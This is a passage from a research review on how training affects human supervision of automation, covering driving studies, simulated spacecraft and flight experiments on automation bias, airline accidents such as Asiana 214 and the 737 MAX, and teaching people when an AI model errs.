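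Victor and colleagues had explained the system's limitations and the driver's responsibility to supervise it. They also tested reminders, which kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers hit the obstacle while looking at it. The researchers attribute this to a mismatch of expectations, in which the drivers saw the obstacle but did not understand that they had to act.

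The San Antonio driver was looking away from the road, and a lesson or an alert that brought his eyes back to it might have saved him. These 21 drivers were already watching the road. They resemble the Culver City driver, who saw the vehicle ahead change lanes but did not intervene. An observer can't distinguish a driver who is waiting for the car to brake from a careful supervisor until it is too late to stop.

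Drivers may have been more passive on the test track than they would be on a highway. Some may have assumed that the researchers would not let them hit anything dangerous, and a driver might reasonably choose to run over a garbage bag. The instructions may also have helped some of the 55 drivers who did not crash in this way. But more than a quarter of the drivers did, even though they knew about the limits, had their hands on the wheel and were watching the road, conditions that many safety campaigns would regard as ideal.

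### What this implies for lessons based on information

One explanation is that drivers can believe a warning and still expect the automation to work. The warning "The system may not respond to every obstacle" is consistent with half an hour of faultless driving. A driver can accept it, repeat it in a test, and still predict that the car will deal with the obstacle in front of her now, which it usually does. Her reaction depends on that prediction, which a quiz about the general warning doesn't measure.

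If this is right, repeating the warning will do little. A lesson would have to tell drivers when to stop waiting. For the Ford, it could be: "When the car ahead changes lanes at highway speed, put your foot over the brake, and press it if there is anything in your lane." This rule connects the limitation to an event the driver can see and an action she can take at once. None of these experiments compared such a rule with an ordinary list of limitations, so its advantage is a guess.

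Giving drivers information seems to work more reliably for decisions they can make in advance. The trained drivers in Merriman and colleagues' study left the automation off in the glare, so they didn't have to rely on reacting in time. Similarly, a driver who knows that her cruise control ignores stopped vehicles at high speed can switch it off when a sign warns of queues ahead. Lessons could concentrate on where and when to use a system, but they would not cover surprises, such as a broken-down car on an otherwise empty highway.

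For these advance decisions, there is little reason yet to use an expensive training format. The manual did as well as a package that took three times as long, and an in-car lesson did no better than a video. Clear text and pictures, with feedback on mistakes, would be a sensible default. The case for simulators and practice cars has to rest on teaching drivers to respond to failures, which they can't rehearse by reading. Even the in-car trainees in Pennsylvania got little such rehearsal, because they knew the barrels and the curve were coming, the track had no other traffic, and the experimenter told them what the system could not do.

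## Is living through failures in training better than being warned of them?

Few of the driving lessons let people experience a failure of the automation. Researchers in process control have compared people who experienced failures during training with people who were only warned of them. Most of this work uses the same simulated spacecraft.

### The spacecraft and its aid

The simulation, called AutoCAMS, represents a life-support system that keeps oxygen, pressure, temperature and other conditions in the cabin within target ranges. The system normally runs by itself, but now and then a valve leaks or a sensor breaks. The operator then has to find the cause, order the right repair and control the affected part by hand for the 60 seconds the repair takes. She also has to record a reading once a minute and click on a symbol whenever it appears, so she can't spend all her time looking for faults.

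The operator's automated aid has an alarm function, which lights a warning when something goes wrong, and a diagnosis function, which identifies the fault and lists the steps for dealing with it. If the alarm fails to light, she may overlook a fault (an omission error). If the diagnosis is false, she may make the wrong repair (a commission error).

The operator can check the aid against the tank levels, the flow rates and a graph of the past few minutes. Each of these stays hidden until she clicks on it and disappears again after ten seconds, so the computer can log everything she looks at. For each diagnosis, the researchers work out beforehand which readings would confirm or refute it. Her automation verification score is the share of those readings she opens before ordering a repair. Her clicks while no alarm is on are a separate measure of how closely she watches for faults the aid has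 not reported.

### Two missed alarms

Bahner and colleagues recruited 24 engineering students and analysed the results of 23. The students spent a four-hour session learning to find and repair faults by hand, and learned to use the aid on another day. All of them heard that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. The aid then handled all ten training faults correctly for half of the students, but gave the other half no alarm for two of the ten. The second group had to write down every fault they noticed, and the experimenter told them after each 20-minute unit how well they had done, so they would learn of any fault they had missed.

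The test lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly, gave no alarm for the tenth and thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the last.

| | Warned only | Warned, and met two missed alarms in training |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while no alarm was on | 14 | 19 |
| Failed to notice the first unannounced fault | 80% | 18% |
| Failed to notice the second unannounced fault | 22% | 18% |

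Both groups had received the same warning, so the warning can't explain the large difference between them at the first unannounced fault. The percentages fit eight people out of ten and two out of eleven, which leaves two of the 23 people unaccounted for. Even in groups this small, a gap this large would arise by chance less than once in 100 times.

The trainees who had experienced failures opened about a third more readings, but this may not be why they saw the fault. People who caught the first unannounced fault had not been watching measurably more than people who missed it. They may have chosen more useful readings or reacted faster to an odd one, or there may have been too few people for a link between watching and catching the fault to show.

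By the second unannounced fault, the warned-only group had caught up. Most of its members had let the first one run until some part of the system was far outside its target range, and they apparently learned as much from this one failure in service as the others had from two failures in training. The benefit of training was therefore that operators learned the lesson before the first failure that mattered. As with practising takeovers in cars, this is valuable because the first real failure could cause an accident. However, the two unannounced faults came only three faults apart, so the first was still fresh in memory.

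### Why the lesson did not spread

The false diagnosis at the end misled 17 of the 23 participants (74%), in almost equal proportions in the two groups. Experiencing missed alarms in training did not visibly protect people against wrong advice from the same aid.

This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the false diagnosis came after the two missed alarms in the test. By then, everyone in the warned-only group had also experienced a failure. The verification scores are better evidence, because Bahner and colleagues calculated them from the first nine faults, before the aid had failed in the test. People in both groups opened about 60% of the relevant readings before accepting a diagnosis. Trainees who had learned to watch for faults that raised no alarm were no more careful in checking the aid's diagnoses than those who had only been warned.

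The reverse also seems to be true. Bahner and colleagues summarize an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper (2006) in which some trainees experienced false diagnoses instead of missed alarms. These trainees later checked diagnoses more thoroughly than people who had only been warned, but they did not look at more readings while the aid was silent. An experiment published in 2016 compared the two kinds of failure directly. In it, 45 people trained for three and a half hours on simulated process control with an aid that either worked perfectly, missed faults or misdiagnosed them, and a week later they were all tested with both kinds of failure. Those who had trained with missed faults were very likely to be misled by a wrong diagnosis.

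The operators trusted one function of the aid but not another, so their trust had what Lee and See call high functional specificity. Muir and Moray (1996), by contrast, had found that distrust spreads from one function of a system to others. Bahner and colleagues consider specificity desirable, and in one respect it is, since a plant controller should keep responding to a good alarm even if the diagnosis that comes with it is sometimes wrong. But specificity also limits what a trainer can achieve with one type of failure, so Bahner and colleagues recommend that training include failures of every function.

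The results do not prove that the trainees' mental models were this specific, because Bahner and colleagues measured what people did, and the two failures require different behaviour. An operator has to keep checking the system without a prompt to catch a silent fault, whereas catching a false diagnosis requires her to stop when a message arrives and compare it with the readings. A trainee could conclude from two missed alarms that the whole aid is unreliable and still have practised only unprompted checking.

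### Looking at the readings and not taking them in

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports two further experiments with the spacecraft, which help explain why warnings achieve so little. In the first, 42 engineering students worked with one of three versions of the aid, and 14 worked without it. The researchers told those with an aid that it was not perfect and that they must check each diagnosis before ordering a repair. The aid then diagnosed 18 faults in a row correctly and misdiagnosed the next one.

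Of the 42 students, 18 followed the false diagnosis. The fault was not difficult to identify, since 13 of the 14 people working without the aid did so correctly. Most of the 18 would probably have found the right answer if the aid had given no diagnosis.

They had not ignored the warning. On average, people with an aid opened 93.5% of the readings that were strictly necessary to verify a diagnosis. (Bahner and colleagues counted a longer list of relevant readings, so the two percentages aren't comparable.) Checking was less complete for complicated faults (91%) than for simple ones (98%). But 11 of the 18 people who followed the false diagnosis had opened every reading that contradicted it.

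When the readings did not fit the diagnosis, people who caught the error spent longer on each one, while those who missed it kept the same pace as on all the earlier faults.

In the second experiment, the researchers stopped the simulation as soon as participants had accepted or rejected the final, false diagnosis, and asked them what they had seen. Eleven of the 88 participants had accepted it. Six had not opened all the necessary readings. The other five had, but four could not report the contents correctly. Three remembered a normal flow of nitrogen, as the false diagnosis would have led them to expect, when the flow had been much lower. Only one person knew that the readings contradicted the aid, and he could not give a clear reason for following it anyway.

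Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". People who are trained to verify everything may do so and still make the error. By the nineteenth fault, opening the readings had become a routine that had never revealed a problem. Someone who has already met a false diagnosis has seen readings that contradicted the aid at least once, and may therefore look for contradictions when checking them again. That would explain why experience helps, but neither experiment tested this explanation.

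### One failure, then a long run of good advice

The second experiment mainly tested the effect of a single failure. For half of the 88 participants, the working session began with a false diagnosis. Everyone then received either five or 20 correct diagnoses before the final false one. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey had already published the same results in *Misuse of automation* (2010), so the two papers count as one piece of evidence.

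| Correct diagnoses before the final false one | Misled, no earlier failure | Misled, one earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Both together | 9 of 44 (20%) | 2 of 44 (5%) |

One earlier failure reduced commission errors by more than three quarters overall, a statistically reliable difference. Manzey and colleagues conclude that direct experience of failures may be an effective countermeasure. However, almost all of the difference comes from the people who had only five correct diagnoses in between. After 20 correct diagnoses, three people who had not experienced an earlier failure were misled, compared with two who had. These numbers are too small to show whether the benefit lasts.

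The logs are further evidence that the effect of experiencing a failure lasts, at least for two hours. Over the four half-hour blocks of the longer session, people who had experienced an early failure opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% for the others, and the gap did not shrink. Their trust fell sharply after the failure and recovered after about 20 correct diagnoses, but they kept checking as thoroughly as before. A trainer who measured only trust at the end of the session would have wrongly concluded that the lesson had worn off.

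This result goes against the simple idea that trust determines how carefully people monitor the automation. The failure may have created a habit of checking that no longer depended on the loss of trust that started it. Checking also took little effort in this task, so people had little reason to stop when their trust returned.

The early failure happened during the work, and no instructor pointed it out, although the warning light would have stayed on after a wrong repair until the operator found the right one. Like the first silent alarm in Bahner and colleagues' test, it shows what people learn from a failure on the job. Training can probably produce the same effect, since Manzey, Bahner and Hueper's trainees also checked more after meeting false diagnoses, but this second experiment did not test training.

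### A warning that names the error

The warnings in the spacecraft experiments were general. Bahner and colleagues' participants heard that the aid might fail, whereas the experienced group found out that its alarm could stay silent. Perhaps a warning that specific would have worked just as well as experience.

The closest test of this idea is an aviation psychology experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 2000, on whether instructions and teamwork reduce automation bias. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes in detail what seems to be the same experiment. In the experiment, 144 students flew four short simulated flights, alone or in crews of two. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, watched a set of gauges and pressed a button whenever they passed a marked point on a map. An aid prompted them when they had to respond to a gauge or the map, but it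 failed to prompt them six times and gave a wrong prompt six times. All the students knew that the aid could make both kinds of mistake and that the gauges and the map were always right.

| What the students heard about checking | Wrong prompts followed (of 6) |
|---|---|
| They could check the aid's prompts | 3.8 |
| They must check the aid's prompts | 3.3 |
| They must check, because people tend to over-rely on such aids and make two kinds of error, with advice on avoiding each | 2.6 |

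Explaining the errors reduced commission errors by about a third compared with the usual instructions. Simply telling people that they must check had no reliable effect, nor did adding the word "Verify" to every prompt or having a second person help watch the instruments.

None of the instructions affected omission errors, even though the fullest version also described these errors and advised students to watch the gauges without waiting for a prompt. Students missed an average of 1.9 of the six unannounced events whichever version they heard.

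A student can remember to do something when a prompt appears, even a wrong one, but she gets no such reminder when the aid misses an event. If that explains the difference, experiencing failures in training is most worthwhile for silent failures, the kind that Bahner and colleagues' trainees learned to catch. One problem with this explanation is that the "Verify" prompt was also a reminder, yet it had no effect. Students may soon have stopped noticing it, because it appeared with every message and most messages were right.

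The two experiments are too different for a firm comparison. Skitka's students practised a simple flight task for five minutes, whereas Bahner and colleagues' students had hours of training on a complicated system. A better test would use one task and three groups: one given a general warning, one told exactly how the alarm can fail, and one that experiences those failures. If the precise warning worked as well as the experience, trainers could use it instead of simulating failures.

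### Can training prevent automation bias?

These results seem to contradict the conclusion of *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Dietrich Manzey, one of its two authors, took part in all the Berlin group's spacecraft experiments, so he knew the results of including failures in training.

If "prevent" means "eliminate", the evidence supports the review. The best-instructed of Skitka's students still followed 2.6 of six wrong prompts on average, although the correct information was on their screens. Two of Bahner and colleagues' eleven experienced trainees still missed each silent fault. But training can reduce errors, although the review's sentence is easy to misread as saying that it is useless. Ten years before the review, Skitka and colleagues had found that training about the bias reduced commission errors. An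 organisation deciding whether to pay for training needs to know how many errors it would avoid, and in these experiments the reductions ranged from nothing to more than three quarters, depending on the lesson and the type of error.

The review's emphasis on attention is better supported. In another of Skitka's experiments, 70 students imagined flying a twin-engine plane with one engine failing. The computer and the gauges indicated different engines. The students read how reliable each source was and chose which engine to turn off. They generally followed the more reliable source, and on average they showed no preference for the computer. They made these choices on paper, with both pieces of evidence side by side. The results suggest that people can weigh an aid's advice against other information quite sensibly once they have taken in both.

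In the spacecraft experiment in which people were stopped and asked what they had seen, ten of the 11 who were misled either had not opened all the readings or could not correctly report them. Training in weighing conflicting evidence would have helped them little, because they had not noticed a conflict.

### The risk of teaching distrust

A trainee who has watched an aid fail may stop using it, which can cause more errors than it prevents. Skitka also compared students who flew the simulated flights with and without the aid. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of the six events it did not announce, while those without it missed only 0.2. But across all 100 events, students with the aid responded correctly to about 89, compared with 84 for those without it. Training that made people ignore this aid would have improved their performance on the unannounced events but lowered it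 overall.

It is also unclear whether lower trust would have protected them. The students with the aid estimated that it gave the right instruction about 82% of the time, when it was actually right 94% of the time, yet they still followed an average of 3.9 of its six wrong prompts. Since they already underrated the aid, the fault lay in how they used it.

Operators can check an aid without rejecting it, and keep most of its advantages. In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, people with an aid opened nearly all the necessary readings and still ordered the right repair for close to 100% of the faults it diagnosed correctly. People without an aid ordered the right repair for about 91% of faults and took longer. The people who checked the aid could keep its advantages because the readings showed within seconds whether it was right. When an operator has no independent evidence to consult,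 experiencing a failure can only make her trust the aid less, as happened to Dzindolet and colleagues' students with the aid for spotting a camouflaged soldier.

Distrust from training may not last long. In the 2016 experiment with 45 people, the differences in trust between the three training groups disappeared during the three-hour test.

Training that cures complacency can also make operators check too much, because even quick checks add up when the aid rarely fails. Suppose it takes 15 seconds to verify a diagnosis. If one diagnosis in 20 is wrong, an operator spends five minutes on checks for each error she could catch. If one in 1,000 is wrong, she spends more than four hours. That may still be worthwhile when an error could kill someone, but for a minor fault she would do better to accept the diagnosis and correct the occasional mistake later.

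### How many failures to include

None of these experiments varied the number of failures in training, so any figure for how many to include is partly a guess. One false diagnosis changed how people checked the aid for the rest of a session. After an alarm failed to sound once in service, misses fell from 80% to 22%. Trust also fell less after a second failure than after the first. These results suggest that people learn most from the first failure of a given kind.

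If so, a trainer with time for four failures should spread them across the aid's functions rather than repeat the same one. Trainees also have to find out that a failure occurred. If an alarm fails to sound and the operator neither notices nor is told afterwards, the session will seem uneventful, which is why the feedback in Bahner and colleagues' training mattered.

Frequent failures in training can also make the aid seem less reliable than it is. Bahner and colleagues' trainees saw it miss two faults in ten, and could reasonably have expected it to miss one in five at work. The trainer can tell people the real failure rate, if it is known, and explain that the training contains far more failures than the job will. It is an open question whether people then adjust their checking to match.

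A real plant or aircraft has many more functions than the spacecraft's aid, and nobody can rehearse every way each could fail. Airlines face this problem when they choose surprise events for pilots' simulator sessions. Silent failures with serious consequences are the strongest candidates for rehearsal, because nothing prompts the operator to look for them and, in Skitka's experiment, describing them in advance did not help.

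## What has professional training achieved for pilots and other operators?

Airline pilots get far more training than the students in the spacecraft experiments or the drivers who watched an eight-minute video. Before they carry passengers in a new type of airliner, they spend weeks in classrooms and simulators and have to pass a test, and they return for regular checks throughout their careers. They are good at what they have rehearsed but much less reliable when a familiar system does something their training left out. This suggests that short lessons don't fail mainly because they are short and easy to skip.

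Airlines could not leave some pilots untrained for an experiment, so researchers can identify which gaps remain after training but cannot measure how many errors the training prevents.

### What experienced pilots did not know

Most airliners have a flight management system, which can steer the aircraft along a route and control its altitude and speed. It has many modes. One might hold a chosen rate of climb, and another a chosen speed. Pilots select a mode, but the system also switches modes by itself, for instance when the aircraft reaches its target altitude. A pilot who has lost track of the current mode may give an instruction that would have been right in a different one.

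Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, describe three studies of pilots and this system on the Boeing 737-300. They first sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots at one airline. The 135 who replied had flown the aircraft for 944 hours on average, yet 45% agreed that the system still had modes and features they did not understand. Many described times when it had surprised them. In one case, air traffic control had told the crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of 31,000 feet, and the pilots did not correct the cruising altitude they had entered. The aircraft did not start its descent at the planned point, and its speed fell from 280 to 190 knots. When the pilots started the descent themselves, the aircraft descended at 6,000 feet a minute to get back to its planned path.

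Pilots with a story like this may have been more likely to reply, so the survey is better evidence of what kinds of problems occur than of how common they are. Sarter and Woods therefore also watched ten crews who were learning to fly the 737-300. The crews mastered the basics within a few sessions. Their later mistakes came from not fully understanding how the parts of the system work together, and some pilots seemed to follow "recipes" without knowing why they worked. The four-hour test at the end of the course covered tasks such as entering a flight plan and setting up a holding pattern, which pilots can often do by following a recipe.

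In the third study, 20 pilots each flew a one-hour simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had regular experience of highly automated cockpits, about 1,000 hours on average, and six were finishing their training. Sarter and Woods built the problems from the first two studies into the flight and asked the pilots questions during it.

| Task or question | Result for the 20 pilots |
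|---|---|
| Routine tasks, such as changing the route | Fewer than 6 had any difficulty |
| Describe how to abort a takeoff at 40 knots | 16 left out switching off the autothrottle |
| Leave the automatic approach mode once the aircraft is lined up to land | 3 knew all three ways, 7 knew none |
| Predict the main mode displays during takeoff | 5 could |
| Explain how the system controls speed in one type of automatic descent | 9 could |

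The aborted takeoff shows why such gaps matter. The autothrottle sets engine power by moving the thrust levers. Below 64 knots during takeoff, it pushes the levers forward again if the pilot only pulls them back, so the pilot has to switch it off first. When Sarter and Woods asked directly about the autothrottle, three of the 16 realised what they had missed. These three had what psychologists call inert knowledge, which a person can recall when asked but does not apply. Most of the others apparently did not know the rule. The rule is useful structural knowledge because it implies a specific action.

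Experience filled some of the gaps. All 14 experienced pilots could program an unplanned descent to avoid other traffic, but five of the six newcomers could not explain how to do so. Yet the two groups differed greatly on only three tasks, and one pilot said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." Experienced pilots tended to keep to the modes they knew well, much as Norman's calculator users pressed "clear" several times. This is sensible on a busy flight, but it means that they seldom find out what they don't know.

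The pilots described the aborted takeoff rather than performing it, and in a real aircraft some might have felt the levers move and held them back. The study was small, and the 737-300 is an old design. Still, the problem extended beyond one airline and one decade. David Learmount, an aviation journalist, reported in 1996 that an international review led by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had found that pilots too often had a limited understanding of what their automation could do and how it behaved. *Some lessons learned about pilots and flight deck automated systems* credits automation with large improvements in safety but says pilots still confuse modes.

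### One exception and a crash in San Francisco

On July 6, 2013, Asiana Airlines flight 214 struck a seawall in front of the runway at San Francisco. Three of the 291 passengers died. Nothing was wrong with the Boeing 777's automation, which worked as its designers had intended. NTSB's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214* sets out how the crew lost control of the aircraft's speed:

1. Five nautical miles from the runway, the aircraft was well above the normal path for landing.
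2. To descend faster, the pilot selected a mode called "flight level change". In this mode the aircraft flies towards the altitude set on the control panel. That altitude was above the aircraft, so it began to climb.
3. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. In this mode, doing so switches the autothrottle to "hold", in which it no longer controls speed. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the change.
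4. He lowered the nose, and the aircraft descended with its engines idling. At 500 feet it had slowed to 137 knots, the correct speed for the approach, and it went on slowing.
5. At about 200 feet the crew realised that they were too low and too slow. They did not try to climb away until they were below 100 feet, when the aircraft could no longer do so.

The pilot had a "faulty mental model" of the automation, according to NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014). He had more than 9,000 flying hours, but UPI's *NTSB* (2013) reports that only 43 were on the 777. All three pilots told investigators they believed the autothrottle should have switched itself on and maintained speed. It does have a "wake-up" feature that does this when the aircraft gets too slow, but not in hold mode.

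Many other 777 pilots did not know about this exception either. Roger Cox, who investigated the crew's actions for the NTSB, explains why in *Automation exceptions and flight path management*. He found that Boeing's manual was unclear about the exception and that the airline's training slides did not mention it. The simulator session demonstrated the wake-up feature but never showed it failing to act. One instructor, who had experienced the exception several times himself, did teach it to his students, including the pilot who later crashed, but that pilot still expected the autothrottle to act. Perhaps seeing the feature work in the demonstration made a stronger impression than the explanation.

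Better knowledge of hold mode would probably have prevented the loss of speed, but the crew could have corrected it without knowing the cause. The weather was clear, and lights beside the runway showed that the aircraft was too low. After its speed fell below 137 knots, 28 seconds passed before anyone pushed the thrust levers forward. The NTSB attributes the crew's poor monitoring to expectation, workload, fatigue and reliance on the automation.

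The NTSB also thought the pilot would probably have noticed the falling speed if he had flown the 777 by hand more often, which fits Kessel and Wickens's finding about manual practice. According to the NTSB's *Operational Factors*, a presentation on the accident, Asiana's policy was to use as much automation as possible, and pilots usually left the autopilot on until 1,000 feet. The NTSB recommended more manual flying, better training on the automation and a simpler design. With training alone, every new 777 pilot would still have had to remember an unusual exception.

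### The system that Boeing left out of the manual

Asiana's pilots could at least have learned about hold mode, but pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX had no such opportunity with software called MCAS. The aircraft had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled when its nose was very high. MCAS compensated by tilting part of the tail to push the nose down. With the FAA's agreement, Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual and training.

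On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor made MCAS repeatedly push down the nose of a Lion Air 737 MAX. The crew had never been taught about the system, and all 189 people on board died. Indonesian investigators listed the missing information among the crash's contributing factors. However, a different crew had flown the same aircraft the evening before, with the same fault and no more knowledge of MCAS. With help from a third pilot in the cockpit, they switched off the electric motor that moves the tail and completed the flight.

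After the crash, Boeing and the FAA told pilots how to respond to such a fault. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew faced one and switched off the motor as instructed. But the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not move the tail with the hand wheel. Power to the motor later came back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died.

Leaving MCAS out of the manual made it harder for the Lion Air pilots to work out what was happening. But the software also had design faults that even a perfect manual would not have fixed. It relied on a single sensor, could act repeatedly, and could tilt the tail so far that pilots struggled to hold the nose up. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem within seconds, but the NTSB concluded in 2019 that the company had not tested this assumption with all the alarms that a failed sensor sets off. Before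 the FAA let the 737 MAX carry passengers again, it required new software as well as simulator training.

### Teaching pilots about their own bias

These accidents involved facts about particular machines. Trainers could instead teach pilots about automation bias in general, which would apply to any aircraft. Professional experience does not seem to protect people from this bias. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a simulator experiment in which nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message, although they later said that such a message alone was not enough evidence.

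In a study by Mosier and colleagues (2001), some professional crews learned about automation bias and the errors it causes, and some saw prompts on their displays to verify the automation's information. Neither measure had a detectable effect, and two pilots together were as prone to the bias as one alone. Some pilots also remembered signs of an engine fire that had never appeared, much as some people in the spacecraft experiment remembered a normal flow of nitrogen.

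Similar training had reduced commission errors among the students tested by Skitka and colleagues. The pilots may have had firmer habits, and an hour of instruction may not change how someone has scanned a cockpit for years. It is also hard to recruit enough professional crews to detect a modest benefit. Such training may therefore still help pilots, but there is no good evidence yet that the students' improvement carries over to them.

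### Emergencies that pilots expect

Pilots regularly practise dangerous events such as engine failures, but they usually know what is coming. To test how much this matters, Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) gave 18 airline pilots three emergencies that pilots must train for: a stall, a sudden change of wind near the ground and an engine failure during takeoff. The pilots responded appropriately and much alike when the emergencies came in the familiar way, but their responses were less appropriate and varied widely between pilots when the same emergencies came unexpectedly.

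The pilots knew what to do once they had recognised the problem, but ordinary training gives them little practice in recognising it. When an instructor announces an engine failure, the pilot does not have to identify it herself. She can therefore pass the same test every year without showing that she would identify the failure on a real flight.

In a Dutch simulator experiment published in 2018, researchers tried a remedy with 20 airline pilots. They all practised the same kinds of failure in a largely unfamiliar small aircraft with two propellers. Ten knew in advance what would fail and repeated each exercise several times. The other ten faced the failures in a mixed order, on different sides of the aircraft and in different winds, and at first knew only that something would go wrong. Both groups flew for about 30 minutes.

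During practice, the pilots given varied exercises took longer to identify the failures than those given predictable ones. In a surprise test afterwards, one engine gradually lost power and the rudder then lost most of its effect. Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice. In the predictable group, four pilots lost control in the air, and three pilots added power when the aircraft stopped responding to their attempts to level the wings, which made the problem worse.

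The groups did not differ in another surprise test, in which the speed display gave false readings. Varied practice seems to have taught these pilots more about uneven engine power rather than a general skill of coping with surprises. What operators learn from automation failures is similarly specific to the failures they experience. The groups were small, and the test followed soon after the practice, so the benefit may not last until the next yearly check. The same method might also work less well for automation, because the failures were in the engine and the rudder, and a pilot surprised by a mode change may have no odd noise or movement to alert her.

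### What regulators ask of airlines

Much of the regulatory change since the Asiana crash has concerned manual flying and surprise. In 2013 the FAA encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often and revised its training rules. Since March 2019, US airlines have had to give pilots simulator practice in flying by hand at low speed and during departures and arrivals, coping with unreliable speed readings, and recovering from stalls and other loss of control. European and American guidance on loss of control also includes training for surprise.

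European rules now allow airlines to replace part of the traditional checks with a programme called evidence-based training. Its scenarios vary, and instructors assess general skills, including controlling the aircraft's path through automation. This is closer than a fixed list of manoeuvres to the varied practice in the Dutch experiment. In the United States, the FAA published non-binding advice in 2022 on how airlines should teach pilots to monitor the flight path and to move between automatic and manual control.

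These measures address the skills that the Asiana crew lacked in the last 28 seconds of the flight. They are less likely to reveal a gap in understanding like the one about hold mode. A pilot can fly well by hand, recover from every stall and still believe that the autothrottle will always activate on its own. To find such beliefs, an examiner would have to ask pilots what the automation will do next in unusual situations, as Sarter and Woods did.

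### Training people to work with an artificial teammate

Some future flight crews may include an AI system that does one member's job. *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration* (Johnson, Demir and colleagues, 2021) compared two ways to prepare people for this. Thirty teams flew a simulated drone and photographed targets on the ground. In each team, one participant planned the route, another took the photographs, and a "synthetic" pilot flew the drone and exchanged typed messages with them. The pilot was really a person in another room who followed a script. The 60 participants were aged 18 to 33 and came from a university and the area around it. They were not professional drone crews.

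Every team had 30 minutes of slides and a 40-minute practice mission. Ten teams received only this basic training. Another ten received coordination training, in which the slides also explained what information each team member had. During their practice, the synthetic pilot set an example by sending or asking for missing information after 20 seconds instead of 60. The last ten received trust-calibration training. They heard that the synthetic pilot was "still in development" and made mistakes, so they would have to be persistent. During their practice, it was slow to answer, and a researcher told them to send the message again.

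The teams then flew five missions, during which two kinds of failure occurred. In an equipment failure, for instance, a screen went blank or one member could no longer message another. In an agent failure, the synthetic pilot misunderstood instructions or, after a simulated cyberattack, flew towards an enemy position while reporting that it was on course.

| Outcome, compared with basic training | Coordination training | Trust-calibration training |
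|---|---|---|
| Sharing information before a teammate asks | Better | No reliable difference |
| Speed of photographing targets | Better | No reliable difference |
| Recovering from agent failures | Better | No reliable difference |
| Recovering from equipment failures | No reliable difference | No reliable difference |
| Agreeing with "I trusted the pilot" after the last mission | No reliable difference | Higher |
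| Longer questionnaire about trust | No reliable difference | No reliable difference |

Johnson and colleagues found that coordination training helped teams handle agent failures but not equipment failures, and that trust-calibration training helped with neither. They had predicted that coordination training would help with equipment failures and trust-calibration training with agent failures. They suggest that coordination training got teams into the habit of sending information promptly, which they needed when the synthetic pilot misunderstood them. Equipment failures required something teams had not practiced in training, such as passing a message through a third person.

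People who received the coordination training recovered from more of the synthetic pilot's failures, although the training did not teach them when those failures would occur. Like the video about drivers' duties, the training seems to have changed behaviour without first correcting a mental model of the machine. But the evidence for this benefit is modest (p = 0.024), because each group had only ten teams and each team faced only three failures. The researchers had also not predicted the benefit, so it needs to be tested in a second experiment. The result for sharing information is more convincing, because the teams practised this in training and the researchers expected it to improve.

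It is doubtful that the other training calibrated trust. It was meant to lower people's expectations at the start, but the reliable difference appeared only at the end, when the teams that received it trusted the synthetic pilot more than the others did. By then the synthetic pilot had failed several times, so the teams whose trust fell may have judged it more accurately. The warning may simply have led the trained teams to excuse the failures, as the explanation seems to have done with Dzindolet and colleagues' students.

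Even well-calibrated trust could hardly have changed what people did in this experiment, because only the synthetic pilot could fly the drone. When it failed, its teammates could only keep sending messages or give up. A pilot who distrusts an autothrottle, by contrast, can move the thrust levers by hand. A fairer test of trust-calibration training would give people a similar choice and count how often they took over when they should have let the automation continue.

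## Can people be taught when an AI model is likely to be wrong?

The drone teams heard that their synthetic pilot made mistakes, but not which mistakes to expect. A lesson about an autothrottle can be more specific, because engineers wrote its rules and an instructor can look them up. An AI model learns from data rather than following rules that engineers wrote, and even its developers find out where it fails only by testing it, so instructors can't teach its weak points until someone has found them.

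Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, turned this into a complete procedure for onboarding. One of the models they used looks for traffic lights in blurred photographs taken from cars. For that model, the procedure works like this:

1. The researchers collect photographs for which they know the right answer. They record what the model answers, what people answer by themselves, and when people choose to use the model's answer.
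2. Software turns each photograph into a list of numbers, so that similar photographs get similar numbers. It then searches for groups of photographs in which people would do better if they relied on the model more, or less.
3. A language model describes each group in words. The software looks for photographs that the description fits wrongly or fails to fit, and the language model revises it. In one case, a description of highways at night became one of uncongested highways at night.
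4. The learner judges a photograph from the group, with the option of using the model's answer, and finds out whether she and the model were right. She then sees the description, how accurate people and the model are in that group, and more photographs from it. At the end she repeats the lessons she got wrong.
5. She works through new photographs without feedback, and the researchers compare her results with those of people who had no lesson.

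The feedback in the fourth step matters because people often don't get any at work. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people who talked with persuasive AI assistants adjusted their reliance to how good the assistants were if they learned the truth afterwards, but showed no significant adjustment if they didn't. Someone who asks a chatbot about history and never checks the answers could use it for years and learn little about where it fails.

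### Errors that people can learn

Onboarding also depends on the model's errors having a pattern that people can grasp. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) call the division between the cases a model gets right and those it gets wrong its error boundary. They studied how people learn this boundary through a production-line game in which a simulated AI called Marvin judged whether each object was defective. Players earned 4 cents for accepting a right judgement and lost 16 for accepting a wrong one. They could instead press a button to get the right answer, which earned nothing. Because they could not judge the objects on their own, they could make money only by learning when Marvin was wrong. Nobody taught them when that was, but they saw the result of every round.

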